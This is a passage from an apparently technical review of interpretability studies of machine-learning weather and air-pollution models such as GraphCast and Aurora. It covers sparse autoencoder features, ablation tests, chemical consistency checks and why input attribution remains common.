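If the weather moved but the land–sea mask did not, a feature that responds to the mask would stay in place and could be mistaken for a grid-locked one. Gu and Last show a land-locked feature that they count as not grid-locked. This suggests that the mask moved too, or that the feature responds to the temperature and humidity typical of land and moved with them. The feature could also have stayed in place but scored just below the threshold for grid-locked.

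The cleanest test would be to rotate all inputs together in longitude, so that GraphCast receives a normal Earth whose continents lie over different mesh nodes. The inputs for the links need no change because they do not contain longitude. Moving only the weather creates impossible conditions, such as the thin, cold air of the Tibetan Plateau above the lowlands of Algeria, and a feature might respond to the mismatch. Rotating all inputs by exactly 120° should reproduce the original forecast apart from rounding errors, so this rotation can be used to check the code.

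A test that takes even less computation is to compare saved states at each original corner with those at its five nearest neighbours. The neighbours lie about 110 km away and receive only 6 links each, while the corner receives 35. Over many years, the weather at the corner and at its neighbours is nearly the same, so the same lasting difference in a feature's activation at most of the 12 corners would suggest an effect of the mesh. The comparison could also show whether the cyclone feature responds more strongly or weakly when a storm passes over a hub.

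### Removing a grid-locked feature

Gu and Last then tested whether the forecast depends on these features. They set each one to zero throughout 48-hour forecasts from six dates in 2020, about two months apart. Removing one of them raised the global z500 error by 1.50 m, or 19 per cent, which implies a normal error of about 7.9 m. Removing the land-locked feature, which covers a similar area, made almost no difference.

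Gu and Last also paired each grid-locked feature with an ordinary one that is active over a similar area and at similarly connected nodes. Matching on connectivity matters because any change at a highly connected node might do damage. But they did not match the features on activation strength, and removing an activation of 10 changes the latent vector ten times as much as removing an activation of 1.

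The larger problem is that the feature may never be zero at its usual nodes. If its activation there is always close to 10, it adds nearly the same vector in every forecast. GraphCast's later layers were trained with that constant present, so removing it could damage the forecast even though a constant carries no information about the weather.

Replacing the activation with its long-term average at each node would show whether the feature is a fixed offset or its variations matter. The error would stay near 7.9 m in the first case and rise in the second. The operator that Gu and Last used for storms removes only the activation above normal, so it would leave a constant feature unchanged.

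Gu and Last conclude that a feature can matter to the forecast without having a recognisable physical meaning. This holds whether the feature is a fixed offset or a signal that changes with the weather, but a fixed offset would be a much less interesting example.

The 19 per cent figure also applies to only one feature. Many of the other grid-locked features have smaller effects, especially those active at fewer nodes, and the effects differ between weather variables. A global error score is more sensitive to features that cover a large area. The vorticity feature in the same comparison had little effect on the global score but a strong effect near storms. For example, an independent extra error of 20 m over 0.1 per cent of the globe would raise a global error of 7.9 m by less than 0.03 m.

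### Do these features relay signals?

Since hubs carry information between distant regions, Gu and Last suggest that grid-locked features might help local signals spread. In a preliminary test, they amplified the vorticity feature and removed grid-locked feature 2954 at the same time. If 2954 relayed the storm's signal, removing it should have weakened the effect far from the storm, but it made almost no difference.

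This is evidence against feature 2954 acting as a relay, but it is weak evidence about the hubs, because removing one direction from the node vectors leaves every long link working. A more direct test would use a single forecast step. After a change at layer 8, the eight remaining layers can carry its effect only about 960 km over the shortest links, so almost any effect farther away must have travelled over longer ones. A researcher could hold the messages on the longer links at their values from the unmodified run and measure how much of the distant effect disappears.

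### Tiles and bands in transformer models

Aurora and ArchesWeather have no hubs, but their patches and attention windows have fixed borders. Beylich and colleagues found traces of both in the changes that single blocks make to the decoded forecast. These changes can show a fine checkerboard at the scale of single patches in Aurora, and larger tiles in ArchesWeather that probably come from its attention windows. The group asks whether such patterns would fade with larger models or more training, much as truncation errors shrink when a numerical model uses a finer grid.

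Tiling could be mistaken for small-scale weather. Aurora's patches are 1° wide, so a pattern that repeats in every patch has 360 waves around the globe. The spectral centroid of the last block's changes to the 10 m wind is close to that, at degree 357. The match may be a coincidence, because the spectrum extends to degree 639 and broad noise could also have a centroid near the middle. Still, some of the apparent shift towards finer scales in Aurora's wind could be tiling, which a narrow peak at degree 360 would indicate.

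In forecasts from the air-pollution version of Aurora, Hu and colleagues saw patch-sized blocks in the ratio of two nitrogen oxides. They also found an SAE feature that was active almost entirely along a single band of latitude. They call this feature spurious and take it as a sign that Aurora uses some artificial spatial structures internally.

Rotating the input in longitude cannot test this feature, because a latitude band looks the same after any rotation. It also cannot test the clear break at the equator that Tempest and colleagues noticed in two channels of the small GraphCast. That break could well be physical, since the Coriolis force changes sign at the equator. Aurora's band might be caused by the border of an attention window, since some borders run along circles of latitude. Cutting a few rows of patches from the polar edge of the input would move the borders relative to the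 Earth, and a feature caused by a border should move with them.

Hu and colleagues' SAEs explained 99.7 per cent of the variance in Aurora's first and last stages but only 78 to 79 per cent in the two coarsest. They suspect attention is the reason, because patches in the coarsest stages can exchange information with all other patches, which makes the representations less likely to stay local. However, the vectors there also have four times as many channels, which could make them harder to reconstruct regardless of attention. Also, if the version they studied keeps Aurora's default attention windows, a single block on the coarsest grid connects patches across only a small part of the globe, and information needs several blocks to travel farther.

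Aurora could also develop features tied to particular places through its position inputs. Kasteleyn and Lucic point out that the model omits the relative position terms usual in Swin Transformers and relies on the absolute location information its encoder adds. They suggest that its attention may therefore depend on where patches are rather than on how far apart they are.

Their attribution maps partly fit this idea. On an ordinary day, 1 January 2020, the influential inputs for Europe clustered around fixed geography such as the mountains of Scandinavia, whereas in the storm of 1987 they followed the fronts. Kasteleyn and Lucic conclude from the storm that Aurora does not rely on geographical shortcuts, but the ordinary day suggests that it does.

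### Edge states, messages and attention heads

No one seems to have published an analysis of GraphCast's edge states, the flow of messages through its mesh, or individual attention heads in any global machine-learning weather model. A head is one of several sets of attention weights that a transformer block computes in parallel, and different heads can pick out different relationships.

Kasteleyn and Lucic come closest. To trace relevance back through Aurora's attention blocks, they had to reverse each window shift exactly so that the relevance returned to the right place on the map. The result combines all attention heads. Their method also divides relevance equally at each skip connection, so it cannot show how much information passed through the connection.

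Each head's attention weights are small enough to store. A default Aurora window contains 2 × 6 × 12 = 144 vectors, so each of the 259,200 vectors on the finest grid has 144 weights per head. That is 37 million numbers per head and block, compared with 133 million in the latent state. One could average each head's weights by direction and distance, then compare days with different winds. A head that follows the flow should shift its attention upwind, unlike one tied to a place. Switching the head off would then show whether the forecast depends on it.

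Normalisation makes GraphCast's messages all about the same size, so their size is a poor guide to their importance. Researchers could instead take one layer and one link length at a time, replace the messages with their long-term averages, and measure how much the forecast worsens. With seven link lengths and 16 layers, this takes 112 runs per starting date. The experiment would also test the finding by Beylich and colleagues that early layers make broad changes and later ones add detail. If that order reflects how GraphCast works, the long links should matter most in the early layers.

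A dictionary for edge states would need careful sampling. Three quarters of the edges are of the shortest kind and only 60 are of the longest, which span 7,050 km, so a random sample of a million edge vectors would include fewer than 200 from the longest edges.

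## Comparing internal findings with the model's outward behaviour

MacMillan and Ouellette present the sea-ice features in GraphCast as evidence of the model's "ability to learn physical representations outside of its training set". Even if those features do follow the ice, this conclusion is too strong. A feature corresponds to a variable, such as ice cover or storm strength, and a network can store the right variables but relate them wrongly. To learn a physical law, it would have to relate them correctly even in conditions that never occurred in the training data.

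In a behavioural test, the researcher changes an input in a way that has a known effect, runs the model and compares the outcome with the known answer, without looking at the latent state. Ordinary forecast scores are a poor substitute, because forecasts with similar errors can differ in physical structure. In *ExtremePhysBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found two forecasts of Tropical Cyclone Meari whose errors differed by at most 10 per cent in each of 15 weather fields, but whose scores for physical structure differed by 9.5 points out of 100.

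### Accurate predictions from the wrong law

In the clearest example, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives exactly. The predicted forces were inaccurate, and the formula that best fit them did not resemble Newton's and changed with the sample of solar systems. A probe could have missed this, because it does not show which of several possible descriptions of a system the network uses.

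Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the input format. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, and a linear probe recovered the true coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, too coarse for computing distances. They switched to continuous coordinates and added noise during training. With these changes, the network fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did, when it received a long history, and represented forces when it received a short one. By the same reasoning, GraphCast and Aurora should favour local rules over curve fitting, because they receive only two past states. But the orbit of one planet follows a far simpler equation than the atmosphere does, so the reasoning may not carry over.

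Climate emulators, similar networks built to simulate decades, provide an example closer to weather. In *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) tested ACE2-ERA5, an emulator that reproduces the observed warming over land since 1981. When they held its carbon dioxide input constant but let ocean temperatures follow observations, the warming over land disappeared. In a similar experiment, physics-based models still warmed by 0.60 K over 34 years, compared with 0.90 K when all influences varied. The emulator reproduces the trend mainly through its carbon dioxide input, while most of the warming in the physical models comes through the ocean.

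### Aurora's air-pollution version

Hu and colleagues tested both the behaviour and the internals of the version of Aurora that forecasts air pollution. Aurora's developers made this version by fine-tuning the weather model on data from the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service (CAMS), which combines a chemical model with observations. The fine-tuned model forecasts ozone, nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide and particles in 12-hour steps. Its inputs include fixed maps of typical emissions but no current emissions.

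Aurora does well on the usual scores, which treat the CAMS analysis as the truth. Bodnar and colleagues report that its error was within 20 per cent of the CAMS forecast's on 96 per cent of targets, and no larger on 76 per cent. Against measurements at ground stations, Aurora did slightly worse than CAMS. *Global probabilistic forecasting of air pollution* (2026) reports four-day forecast errors of 17.3 µg/m³ for Aurora, 16.4 for CAMS and 14.4 for the paper's own model, which computes how the wind transports pollution instead of learning it.

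The tests rely on three fast reactions. Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) into nitric oxide (NO) and an oxygen atom. The atom joins an oxygen molecule to form ozone (O₃). Nitric oxide then reacts with ozone to give nitrogen dioxide again:

NO₂ + sunlight → NO + O

O + O₂ → O₃

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

By themselves, these reactions only move oxygen atoms around, so the sum of O₃ and NO₂ stays constant. In steady sunlight the first and last reactions balance, which gives the Leighton relationship:

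J [NO₂] = k [NO] [O₃]

The brackets stand for concentrations, J depends on sunlight, and k is the rate constant of the last reaction. At night the first reaction stops, and each added NO molecule destroys one ozone molecule, a process chemists call titration.

Ozone builds up when fragments of volatile organic compounds (VOCs), which come from fuels, solvents and trees, turn NO back into NO₂ without using ozone. Extra nitrogen oxides therefore tend to raise ozone where VOCs are plentiful and lower it where VOCs are scarce.

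### Adding nitrogen oxides everywhere

Hu and colleagues first checked whether the three gases were consistent with one another in an ordinary forecast. They mapped the share of nitrogen oxides present as NO₂ and the value of J that the Leighton relationship implies. The CAMS maps were smooth, but Aurora's were noisy and had large blank areas where at least one of the gases had a concentration of zero or less.

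This test is harsher than it looks because the true concentration of NO is close to zero over much of the globe at night. A tiny error can therefore push the forecast below zero, and a ratio of two tiny numbers is bound to be noisy. Repeating the maps only for polluted air in daylight would show whether the gases are also inconsistent where the chemistry is active.

In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues added the same amount of NO and NO₂ to every grid cell, at every level and in both input states, and repeated this for forecasts started throughout the year from June 2022. With 5 parts per billion (ppb) of each gas added, the median surface ozone after 12 hours was 6.1 ppb lower than in the normal forecast, and ozone fell in 89 per cent of cells.

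Ozone falls, as expected, since extra NO should remove it quickly. Titration by 5 ppb of NO can remove at most 5 ppb of ozone. Added NO₂ removes some more at night through slower reactions, while sunlight restores part of the loss. The median drop of 6.1 ppb over day and night together therefore seems high, but only a chemical model given the same disturbance could confirm this, and the study includes no such run.

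Some of the ozone concentrations became negative, which is physically impossible, so no reference model is needed to identify the error. The rate of titration is k [NO] [O₃], so it falls to zero as the ozone runs out. If a cell contains 4 ppb of ozone and Aurora subtracts 6 ppb, its learned response has not weakened as it should. Setting negative values to zero in the output would hide the error without correcting that response.

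After 72 hours the median had moved to 0.5 ppb above the normal forecast. Hu and colleagues take the lasting effect as a sign that Aurora neither disperses the disturbance nor returns it to chemical balance. The change of sign is not necessarily an error, because in the real atmosphere nitrogen oxides can first destroy ozone and then help to form it as the air mixes and the sun rises. In clean air, one molecule of nitrogen oxides can lead to several molecules of ozone before it is removed, so the correct value after three days could be well above 0.5 ppb. The experiment is also far outside the training data, because air over remote oceans normally contains less than 0.1 ppb of nitrogen oxides.

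With a smaller addition of 0.5 ppb, ozone rose in parts of South America, central Africa and Southeast Asia, where forests emit large amounts of VOCs. This is the textbook response, but Aurora's variables don't include VOCs. Hu and colleagues point out that the model may have learned where ozone responds this way without learning why.

Comparing different years can separate the two. According to *Global warming makes nitrogen oxide abatement key to ozone pollution mitigation*, summer ozone in many North American and European cities has shifted over the past three decades from being limited by VOCs to being limited by nitrogen oxides. Ozone in such a city should therefore respond differently to added nitrogen oxides in 2003 and in 2022. A model that had learned only the map would give much the same response in both years.

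### One column over Beijing

In a supplementary experiment, Hu and colleagues added 100 ppb of nitrogen oxides to the column of grid cells nearest Beijing. After 12 hours, ozone had changed by up to 2.1 ppb near the source. Ozone had also risen over Japan and fallen over India and southern Russia, and NO₂ had changed across East Asia and India. By 72 hours, the NO₂ response had grown and reached the Middle East.

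This is the strongest evidence in the study that Aurora has learned a wrong relation, because the limit on the response is simple. Delhi is about 3,800 km from Beijing, so pollution would need to travel at

3,800 km / 12 h ≈ 88 m/s

and mostly against the prevailing westerly winds. The response over Japan is less clearly impossible, since a strong jet stream could carry air that far. The changes far away are small, and Hu and colleagues regard most of the global ozone response at 72 hours as numerical noise. The experiment also used only one starting date.

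Weather networks can pass tests of this kind. When Hakim and Masanam introduced a local disturbance in Pangu-Weather, the signals spread outward at realistic speeds, including about 20 m/s along the equator, which is typical of tropical gravity waves. They had expected the disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the model's training forbids that. A steady heat source in the tropics produced the wave pattern that theory predicts, and a low that normally grew into a hurricane decayed when they removed all the humidity. Hakim and Masanam compared these results with theory only qualitatively. Changing the temperature over Beijing in the air-pollution version of Aurora would show whether its problem is specific to chemistry or occurs with any local disturbance.

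### Fading smoke

To test whether Aurora can carry an existing plume, Hu and colleagues followed carbon monoxide, a common tracer of smoke, from fires in Spain, Alaska and central Russia in the summer of 2022. The Spanish fires, in Galicia, burned about 25,600 hectares. In the CAMS forecast, a plume drifted north from them for two days. In Aurora's forecast from the same starting state, the plume was already smoother and weaker after one day. Results were similar for the other two fires.

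Missing fire emissions and transport errors can both make Aurora's carbon monoxide differ from the CAMS forecast. CAMS keeps adding smoke while the fires burn, but Aurora receives no fire emissions after the forecast starts, so its carbon monoxide should decrease near the fires even if it moves the air perfectly. The smoke already in the air is a better test of transport, because carbon monoxide lasts for weeks and should drift away largely intact. A transport model with fire emissions switched off at the start would be the right reference.

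Even then, a fading plume would not prove that Aurora lacks a representation of transport. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes the "double penalty", in which a forecast that puts a sharp feature in the wrong place is penalised twice, once for the miss and once for the false alarm. Suppose a plume of 10 units is equally likely to end up in any of three cells. A forecast that puts it in one of them has a total absolute error of 0 a third of the time and 20 otherwise, or 13.3 on average. A forecast with no plume always has an error of 10. Training on such errors therefore rewards the model for removing smoke whose position is uncertain, however well it represents the wind.

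The smoothing also occurs beyond these fires. *Synergistic Neural Forecasting of Air Pollution with Stochastic Sampling* (2025) shows that Aurora weakened or missed local peaks of particles and dust in June 2022, while a model that generates forecasts by random sampling kept them sharper.

### Inside the same model

Hu and colleagues then looked for chemistry in the latent states. They applied PCA to the four vertical levels that enter Aurora's processor and the four that leave it, and coloured maps by the first three components, which account for about 45 to 60 per cent of the variance at each level. The maps of the entering levels mostly resemble geography and the large-scale circulation, with the Andes and the Tibetan Plateau clearly visible. Among the levels that leave, one shows a pattern that may follow human activity and another shows a sharp boundary between day and night. Either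 pattern could be related to chemistry, but Aurora also receives fixed emission maps and the time of day as inputs, which could explain them instead.

The group concludes that Aurora's representations are still organised mainly around the weather it learned before fine-tuning. The maps support this for the leading components. The maps are only weak evidence that the chemistry is missing, because about half of the variance lies outside those components and PCA easily misses small or local signals. Wind and sunlight also control where pollution goes and how fast it reacts, so weather would probably dominate the latent state even in a model with perfect chemistry. Applying the same PCA to Aurora before fine-tuning would show how much fine-tuning changed the representations.

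For a finer decomposition, Hu and colleagues used AuroraScope, their set of 48 SAEs with 475,136 features in total. It reconstructs the deepest stages less well than the outer ones. Some features resemble plumes, ocean circulations or the day-night cycle, and others are artefacts such as the latitude band described earlier.

To find features that matter, the group ranked them by the largest share of any one patch's latent vector x that a feature supplies:

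share = α² / ‖x − b‖²

where α is the feature's activation and b the SAE's constant vector. They removed each of the top ten everywhere on the globe and ran one 12-hour step. Results for two of them follow, as averages over the globe that ignore the sign of the change.

| Feature removed | Change in surface ozone | Change in surface NO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2712 | 0.84 ppb | 0.063 ppb |
| 2866 | 0.82 ppb | 0.037 ppb |

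In single grid cells, removing feature 2712 changed ozone by as much as 24 ppb and NO₂ by as much as 57 ppb. Features 2712 and 2866 clearly influence the forecast, although the study includes no comparison with random directions. But removing either one altered all the pollutants at once. The ozone changes for feature 2712 followed coastlines and the large-scale circulation, and the NO₂ changes for feature 2866 did not consistently match cities or other large sources.

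The group's method of choosing features makes such broad effects likely. A share of 0.81 means that the feature's contribution is 90 per cent as long as the vector x − b. Removing that contribution takes away most of what distinguishes the patch from any other, including its weather. Features that encode a single reaction would probably have small shares and rank far down the list.

The three reactions link ozone to both nitrogen oxides, so joint changes are not a sign of bad chemistry either. The relative sizes of the changes are a better test. If removing feature 2712 had only shifted the balance of the fast reactions, NO₂ would have fallen by the same amount wherever ozone rose, and the two average changes would be equal in size. The average ozone change is instead 13 times as large, so at least 0.78 of the 0.84 ppb must have another cause, such as altered mixing or slower chemistry. Mapping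 the change in O₃ + NO₂ would show where the fast reactions could explain the result.

### Walrus and flows with known equations

For most of their tests, Hu and colleagues had no exact answer to check their results against. Simulated fluids provide one, and Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) used them in *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics* to study a model called Walrus. Walrus, from the research group Polymathic, is a general model of fluids and other continuous media. It is not a weather model, but they used the same method, training an SAE on one of its layers.

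Rosenfeld and Sonnewald chose shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up into eddies. They used enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid rotates, to sort through more than 20,000 features. Some groups of features played similar roles in several versions of the flow, which they call "piecewise consistency". But the pattern was intermittent and did not match the standard ways of dividing such a flow into physical parts. Structures in Walrus's forecasts were also too spread out in some cases and too concentrated in others. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald connect part of these errors to changes in which features were active. They caution that some of the structure they found in the features may come from the sparse autoencoder (SAE) or from the choice of a single layer.

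A simulation allows a stricter test than ERA5 does because the researcher knows the equation and can change one parameter at a time. For a two-dimensional incompressible fluid in a periodic box with no outside force, the vorticity ω obeys

dZ/dt = −ν ∫ |∇ω|² dA, with Z = ½ ∫ ω² dA

where Z is the enstrophy and ν the viscosity. Doubling the viscosity doubles the initial rate of loss for the same flow. A feature that represents this process should respond accordingly, and removing it should change the rate of loss in the forecast. The real atmosphere has no adjustable viscosity, and ERA5 mixes physical equations with corrections from observations. Choosing features by their relation to enstrophy has a cost, though: it can overlook features for other parts of the physics, and a match with enstrophy is then partly a result of the selection.

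### When the two kinds of test agree or disagree

If a model passes a behavioural test and also has a feature for the quantity involved, the case for learned physics is stronger but still incomplete, because the model might pass without using the feature. If it does use the feature, removing it should make the model fail. The hurricane test run on Pangu-Weather could be adapted to check this in GraphCast. One could start with a weak low that normally grows, suppress the cyclone feature, and see whether the low still develops and whether its development still depends on humidity. No published study seems to have combined a behavioural test with feature removal in this way.

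If a model has a clear feature for a variable but fails the test, that would mean the network encodes the variable, or something correlated with it, but relates it poorly to other quantities. A model can also pass the test without a clear feature, because a network can spread a calculation over many directions or use quantities that meteorologists have not named.

A model with recognisable internal features need not respond well to a physical test. In *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026) let four models run freely for 30 days and then replaced the forecast temperatures with the true ones every six hours. Temperature and wind constrain each other in the atmosphere, so the winds should improve too. They also tested wind insertion in the same way. Across both tests, the overall benefit to the fields they had not replaced was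 46.2 per cent for the weather version of Aurora and 20.5 per cent for GraphCast, which has the best-documented features but did worst of the four. Inserting temperatures at all 37 levels made GraphCast unstable until they left out the top 11. The runs lasted 60 days, far longer than GraphCast's training rollouts, so the result is little evidence about its six-hour physics.

In the air-pollution version of Aurora, both the internal and the behavioural tests gave poor results. The simplest interpretation is that the model has learned some chemical sensitivities but no coherent chemical mechanism. The SAEs could well have caused the tangled features, but they cannot explain the negative ozone or the response over India, which came from the model itself with no SAE involved.

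Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that an SAE can itself mix separate directions. They built artificial vectors from 50 known directions, with 11 active on average, and trained an SAE that could use only five for each vector. The SAE mixed directions that tended to occur together. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true directions under the same limit, so training favours the wrong dictionary when the limit is too strict. *Feature Hedging* (2025) finds similar mixing when a dictionary has too few features. Pollutants are an obvious candidate for such mixing, because still air lets several of them build up together and strong wind disperses them all.

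This reply can be tested. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, the average overlap between pairs of dictionary directions was smallest when the SAE used the correct number of features. Retraining a few of the AuroraScope SAEs with different limits on this number would show whether the overlap has a minimum and whether the features of the SAEs near that minimum affect fewer pollutants. Hu and colleagues suggest probing the latent states directly, without the dictionary, for the rates at which chemical reactions produce and destroy ozone, taken from a chemical model. If a probe recovered those rates in new weather better than the inputs alone allow, but no single feature did, the dictionary would be the more likely reason that single features affect several pollutants. If the probe also failed, Aurora would be the more likely reason.

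## Why most explanations of weather models still use input attribution

Most published explanations of machine learning in meteorology score the importance of a model's inputs without examining its latent states. As of November 2026, ten studies had focused mainly on the latent states of a global weather model.

| Date | Study | Model | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | Richards and Balan | Aurora | linear probes |
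| Dec 2025 | MacMillan and Ouellette | GraphCast | sparse autoencoder, steering |
| Apr 2026 | Tempest and colleagues | GraphCast (small) | principal components |
| May 2026 | Cheon | SONNY | sparse autoencoder, steering |
| June 2026 | Kasteleyn and Lucic | Aurora (small) | principal components, attribution |
| July 2026 | Hu and colleagues | Aurora, air pollution | sparse autoencoders, steering |
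| Oct 2026 | Mathai and colleagues | GraphCast | sparse autoencoders |
| Oct 2026 | Beylich and colleagues | GraphCast, Aurora, ArchesWeather | intermediate decoding |
| Oct 2026 | Liu and colleagues | GraphCast | sparse autoencoders |
| Nov 2026 | Gu and Last | GraphCast | sparse autoencoder, steering |

Six of the ten studies cover GraphCast, four cover Aurora, and none covers AIFS, which ECMWF runs operationally. A looser definition would add about five more: Cheon's ensemble study, the free-energy work at LMU Munich, the short abstract on Aurora's encoder, and the two projects that trained decoders on frozen states to predict soil moisture and rock weathering. Work on regional models began slightly earlier. *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (April 2025) describes probing a rainfall model for the mechanisms that produce rain.

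The attribution literature is larger and older than the literature on probing and dictionary learning. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction*, list 33 attribution studies in one table, the earliest from 2018. The table is incomplete and stops in early 2024, so the number is almost certainly higher now. *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (2024) described explainable AI as a particularly active field in climate physics.

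The two counts aren't directly comparable, though, because the 33 studies explain networks built for narrower tasks, such as predicting hail, visibility or the size of a tropical cyclone, and none explains a global forecaster like GraphCast. Attribution studies of global forecasters are also scarce. They include the analysis of Hurricane Laura, the Aurora toolkit by Koprolin and colleagues, the relevance maps for Aurora, and a sensitivity study of Storm Xynthia that Koprolin and colleagues cite. Nobody seems to have counted them all, but internal studies of these models could well be as common as attribution studies by now.

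Cheon, Liu and colleagues, and Beylich and colleagues all write that earlier work mostly related predictions to inputs. Each was introducing an internal analysis and had a reason to stress its novelty. But Yang and colleagues, who were surveying the field rather than promoting a method, also describe a heavy reliance on attribution and call it a critical limitation.

### A long head start

Input attribution is more common in large part because its methods are older. The table below compares the year each method was introduced with the year of its first weather or climate study. LIME fits a simple linear model around a single prediction, SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory, and Grad-CAM uses gradients to map the regions that support an output. The dates of first use for the attribution methods come from Yang and colleagues' table, which may omit earlier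 examples.

| Method | Introduced | First weather or climate study | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 2015 | 2020 | 5 years |
| LIME | 2016 | 2021 | 5 years |
| Grad-CAM | 2017 | 2021 | 4 years |
| SHAP | 2017 | 2021 | 4 years |
| Integrated Gradients | 2017 | 2022 | 5 years |
| Sparse autoencoders on language models | 2023 | 2025 | 2 years |

By this measure, researchers applied dictionary learning to weather models faster than they applied attribution. The comparison somewhat favors dictionary learning, because meteorologists had few deep networks to explain in 2017 and many in 2023. Still, the documented dates suggest, but do not establish, that internal studies are rare mainly because the methods are new.

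### Ease and cost

Attribution takes less preparation than internal analysis. Perturbation methods need only a model that can be run, and gradient methods need one that is differentiable. Koprolin and colleagues' toolkit installs with one command, and a saliency map for Aurora takes a single backward pass. Internal analysis also has some ready-made tools, including Tempest and colleagues' GraphCast viewer and the published dictionaries for GraphCast and Aurora. Gu and Last ran their experiments without training their own dictionary.

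Not all attribution is cheap. RISE, one of the methods in the toolkit, hides random parts of the input and records how the forecast changes. With 32 random masks, two independent sets gave maps with an average correlation of only 0.06. With 1,024 masks the correlation was 0.68. The toolkit masks one variable at a time, so maps for five variables would take

5 × 1,024 = 5,120 runs of Aurora

for one forecast. Eleven such forecasts would take about as many model runs as the 40 years of GraphCast states that MacMillan and Ouellette recorded, and a recording can serve for every storm in the archive.

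The computing power and storage needed to record internal states are a constraint, but probably not the main one. Kasteleyn and Lucic had to use the small version of Aurora because their computing power was limited, but Cheon used only four hours on one graphics processor, which any university group working on machine learning could have arranged.

### Which weights are public

Without a model's weights, outsiders cannot record its latent states or compute its gradients. If the owner lets them run forecasts, they can still perturb the inputs, so closed weights favour this simplest kind of attribution. In *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science*, a white paper submitted to the US National Academies, Kelp, Arzani and colleagues (2026) say open models are necessary for verifying that a prediction can be trusted, though they name no closed weather model.

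The best-known models have public weights, so lack of access cannot explain why so few people have looked inside them. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) lists public locations for the weights of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) uses published versions of both, along with FengWu, another global model. Aurora's weights are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Still, none of the ten internal studies examines Pangu-Weather or FengWu.

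These four models date from 2022 to 2024, so we can't infer from them how open the newest ones are. FourCastNet 3, from 2025, is open enough that the rock-weathering team could extract its encoder states. Access to weights could become a more serious obstacle with later models.

Public weights can also come in several versions. The GraphCast version that Google DeepMind labels "operational" has 13 pressure levels and received extra training on ECMWF analyses from 2016 to 2021. The published dictionaries were fitted to the 37-level version, which Gu and Last also call operational. A dictionary fitted to one version may not suit another, so a study has to identify its version exactly, as Liu and colleagues do by citing the code revision. Kelp and colleagues add that developers rarely release details of how they prepared the data, such as the averages and standard deviations used to scale each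 variable. Without these details, even a model with public weights is hard to evaluate reliably.

### Labels, people and users

Unlike a dictionary feature, an attribution map for temperature at 850 hPa has a name and a unit from the start. Liu and colleagues point out that extending their method beyond cyclones requires a separate physical definition for each phenomenon, and that fronts and convection are harder to define than a compact storm. This difficulty is well documented, but no one knows how many studies it has prevented.

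Kelp and colleagues blame a shortage of people trained in both Earth science and the evaluation of AI systems. This is an informed opinion, not based on a survey. The ten studies come from nine teams, which suggests that people with both kinds of training are uncommon but not extremely rare. The white paper also proposes using AI systems to help probe and interpret other models, which could ease the shortage.

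Input attribution may also persist because forecasters mostly want to know about inputs and errors. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) reflects this assumption. It presents heatmaps of the radar input that show why a model predicts that a rain cell will grow or decay over the next hour. But the tool's existence doesn't show that forecasters prefer it to internal analysis. Koprolin and colleagues have not yet evaluated their own design with weather or climate scientists. This explanation is plausible, but it remains an inference.

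### The argument for looking inside

Kelp and colleagues argue that the field should move beyond input attribution. They call existing attribution methods "largely correlational" and point out that a method can identify the right inputs even when the model's calculation has nothing to do with the physics. They are most concerned about conditions outside the training data. For example, a model might predict ground-level ozone from its correlation with temperature, then fail when wildfire smoke or lower emissions change that correlation.

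"Correlational" is not quite the right criticism. Changing an input and rerunning the model is an experiment, and it shows a causal effect on the forecast. A gradient likewise gives the exact effect of a very small change. What these methods leave out is the route from input to output. Take two networks that forecast tomorrow's temperature from today's temperature T, in °C:

f(T) = T + 1

g(T) = min(T + 1, 45)

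Below 44 °C, the two models give identical forecasts and gradients, so no attribution map for ordinary weather can distinguish them. But g fails in record heat. Examining its weights might reveal its upper limit beforehand, but a behavioural test that feeds it hotter air might also do so and would be easier.

The white paper notes that language models can write out intermediate reasoning, whereas weather models can't. It therefore calls the study of internal representations "the only means" of finding out how weather models reach a forecast. This is slightly overstated, because behavioural tests can rule out some explanations, as the paper's section on perturbation experiments implies. But Kelp and colleagues are right that input-output tests alone cannot identify the calculation.

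Developers of physical weather models can often trace a forecast error to a specific assumption, such as the formula for cloud formation, but a neural network has no such formula to inspect. Beylich and colleagues note that machine-learning forecasts have known faults, including too much smoothing, and that it is often unclear where these arise or how to correct them. Developers could use internal analysis to search for the source, although no study has yet used it to find a fault and then train a better global model.

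Three of the nine people who wrote the white paper also worked on the study of the internal states of Aurora's air-pollution version. They are advocates of the approach, though this doesn't weaken their reasoning.

### The argument for staying with the inputs

Users often want to know where a forecast came from, and attribution answers that directly. Koprolin and colleagues give an example for humidity at 850 hPa over Zurich, starting from the weather at 12:00 UTC on 15 July 2024. Integrated Gradients assigned a positive contribution to temperature southeast of the city and a negative one to an area near Lyon. RISE, which works quite differently, highlighted similar regions. At longer lead times, the influence moved upwind to western France and northern Spain. Koprolin and colleagues caution that such agreement does not establish a physical mechanism. Even so, a meteorologist can read the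 maps without knowing anything about latent states.

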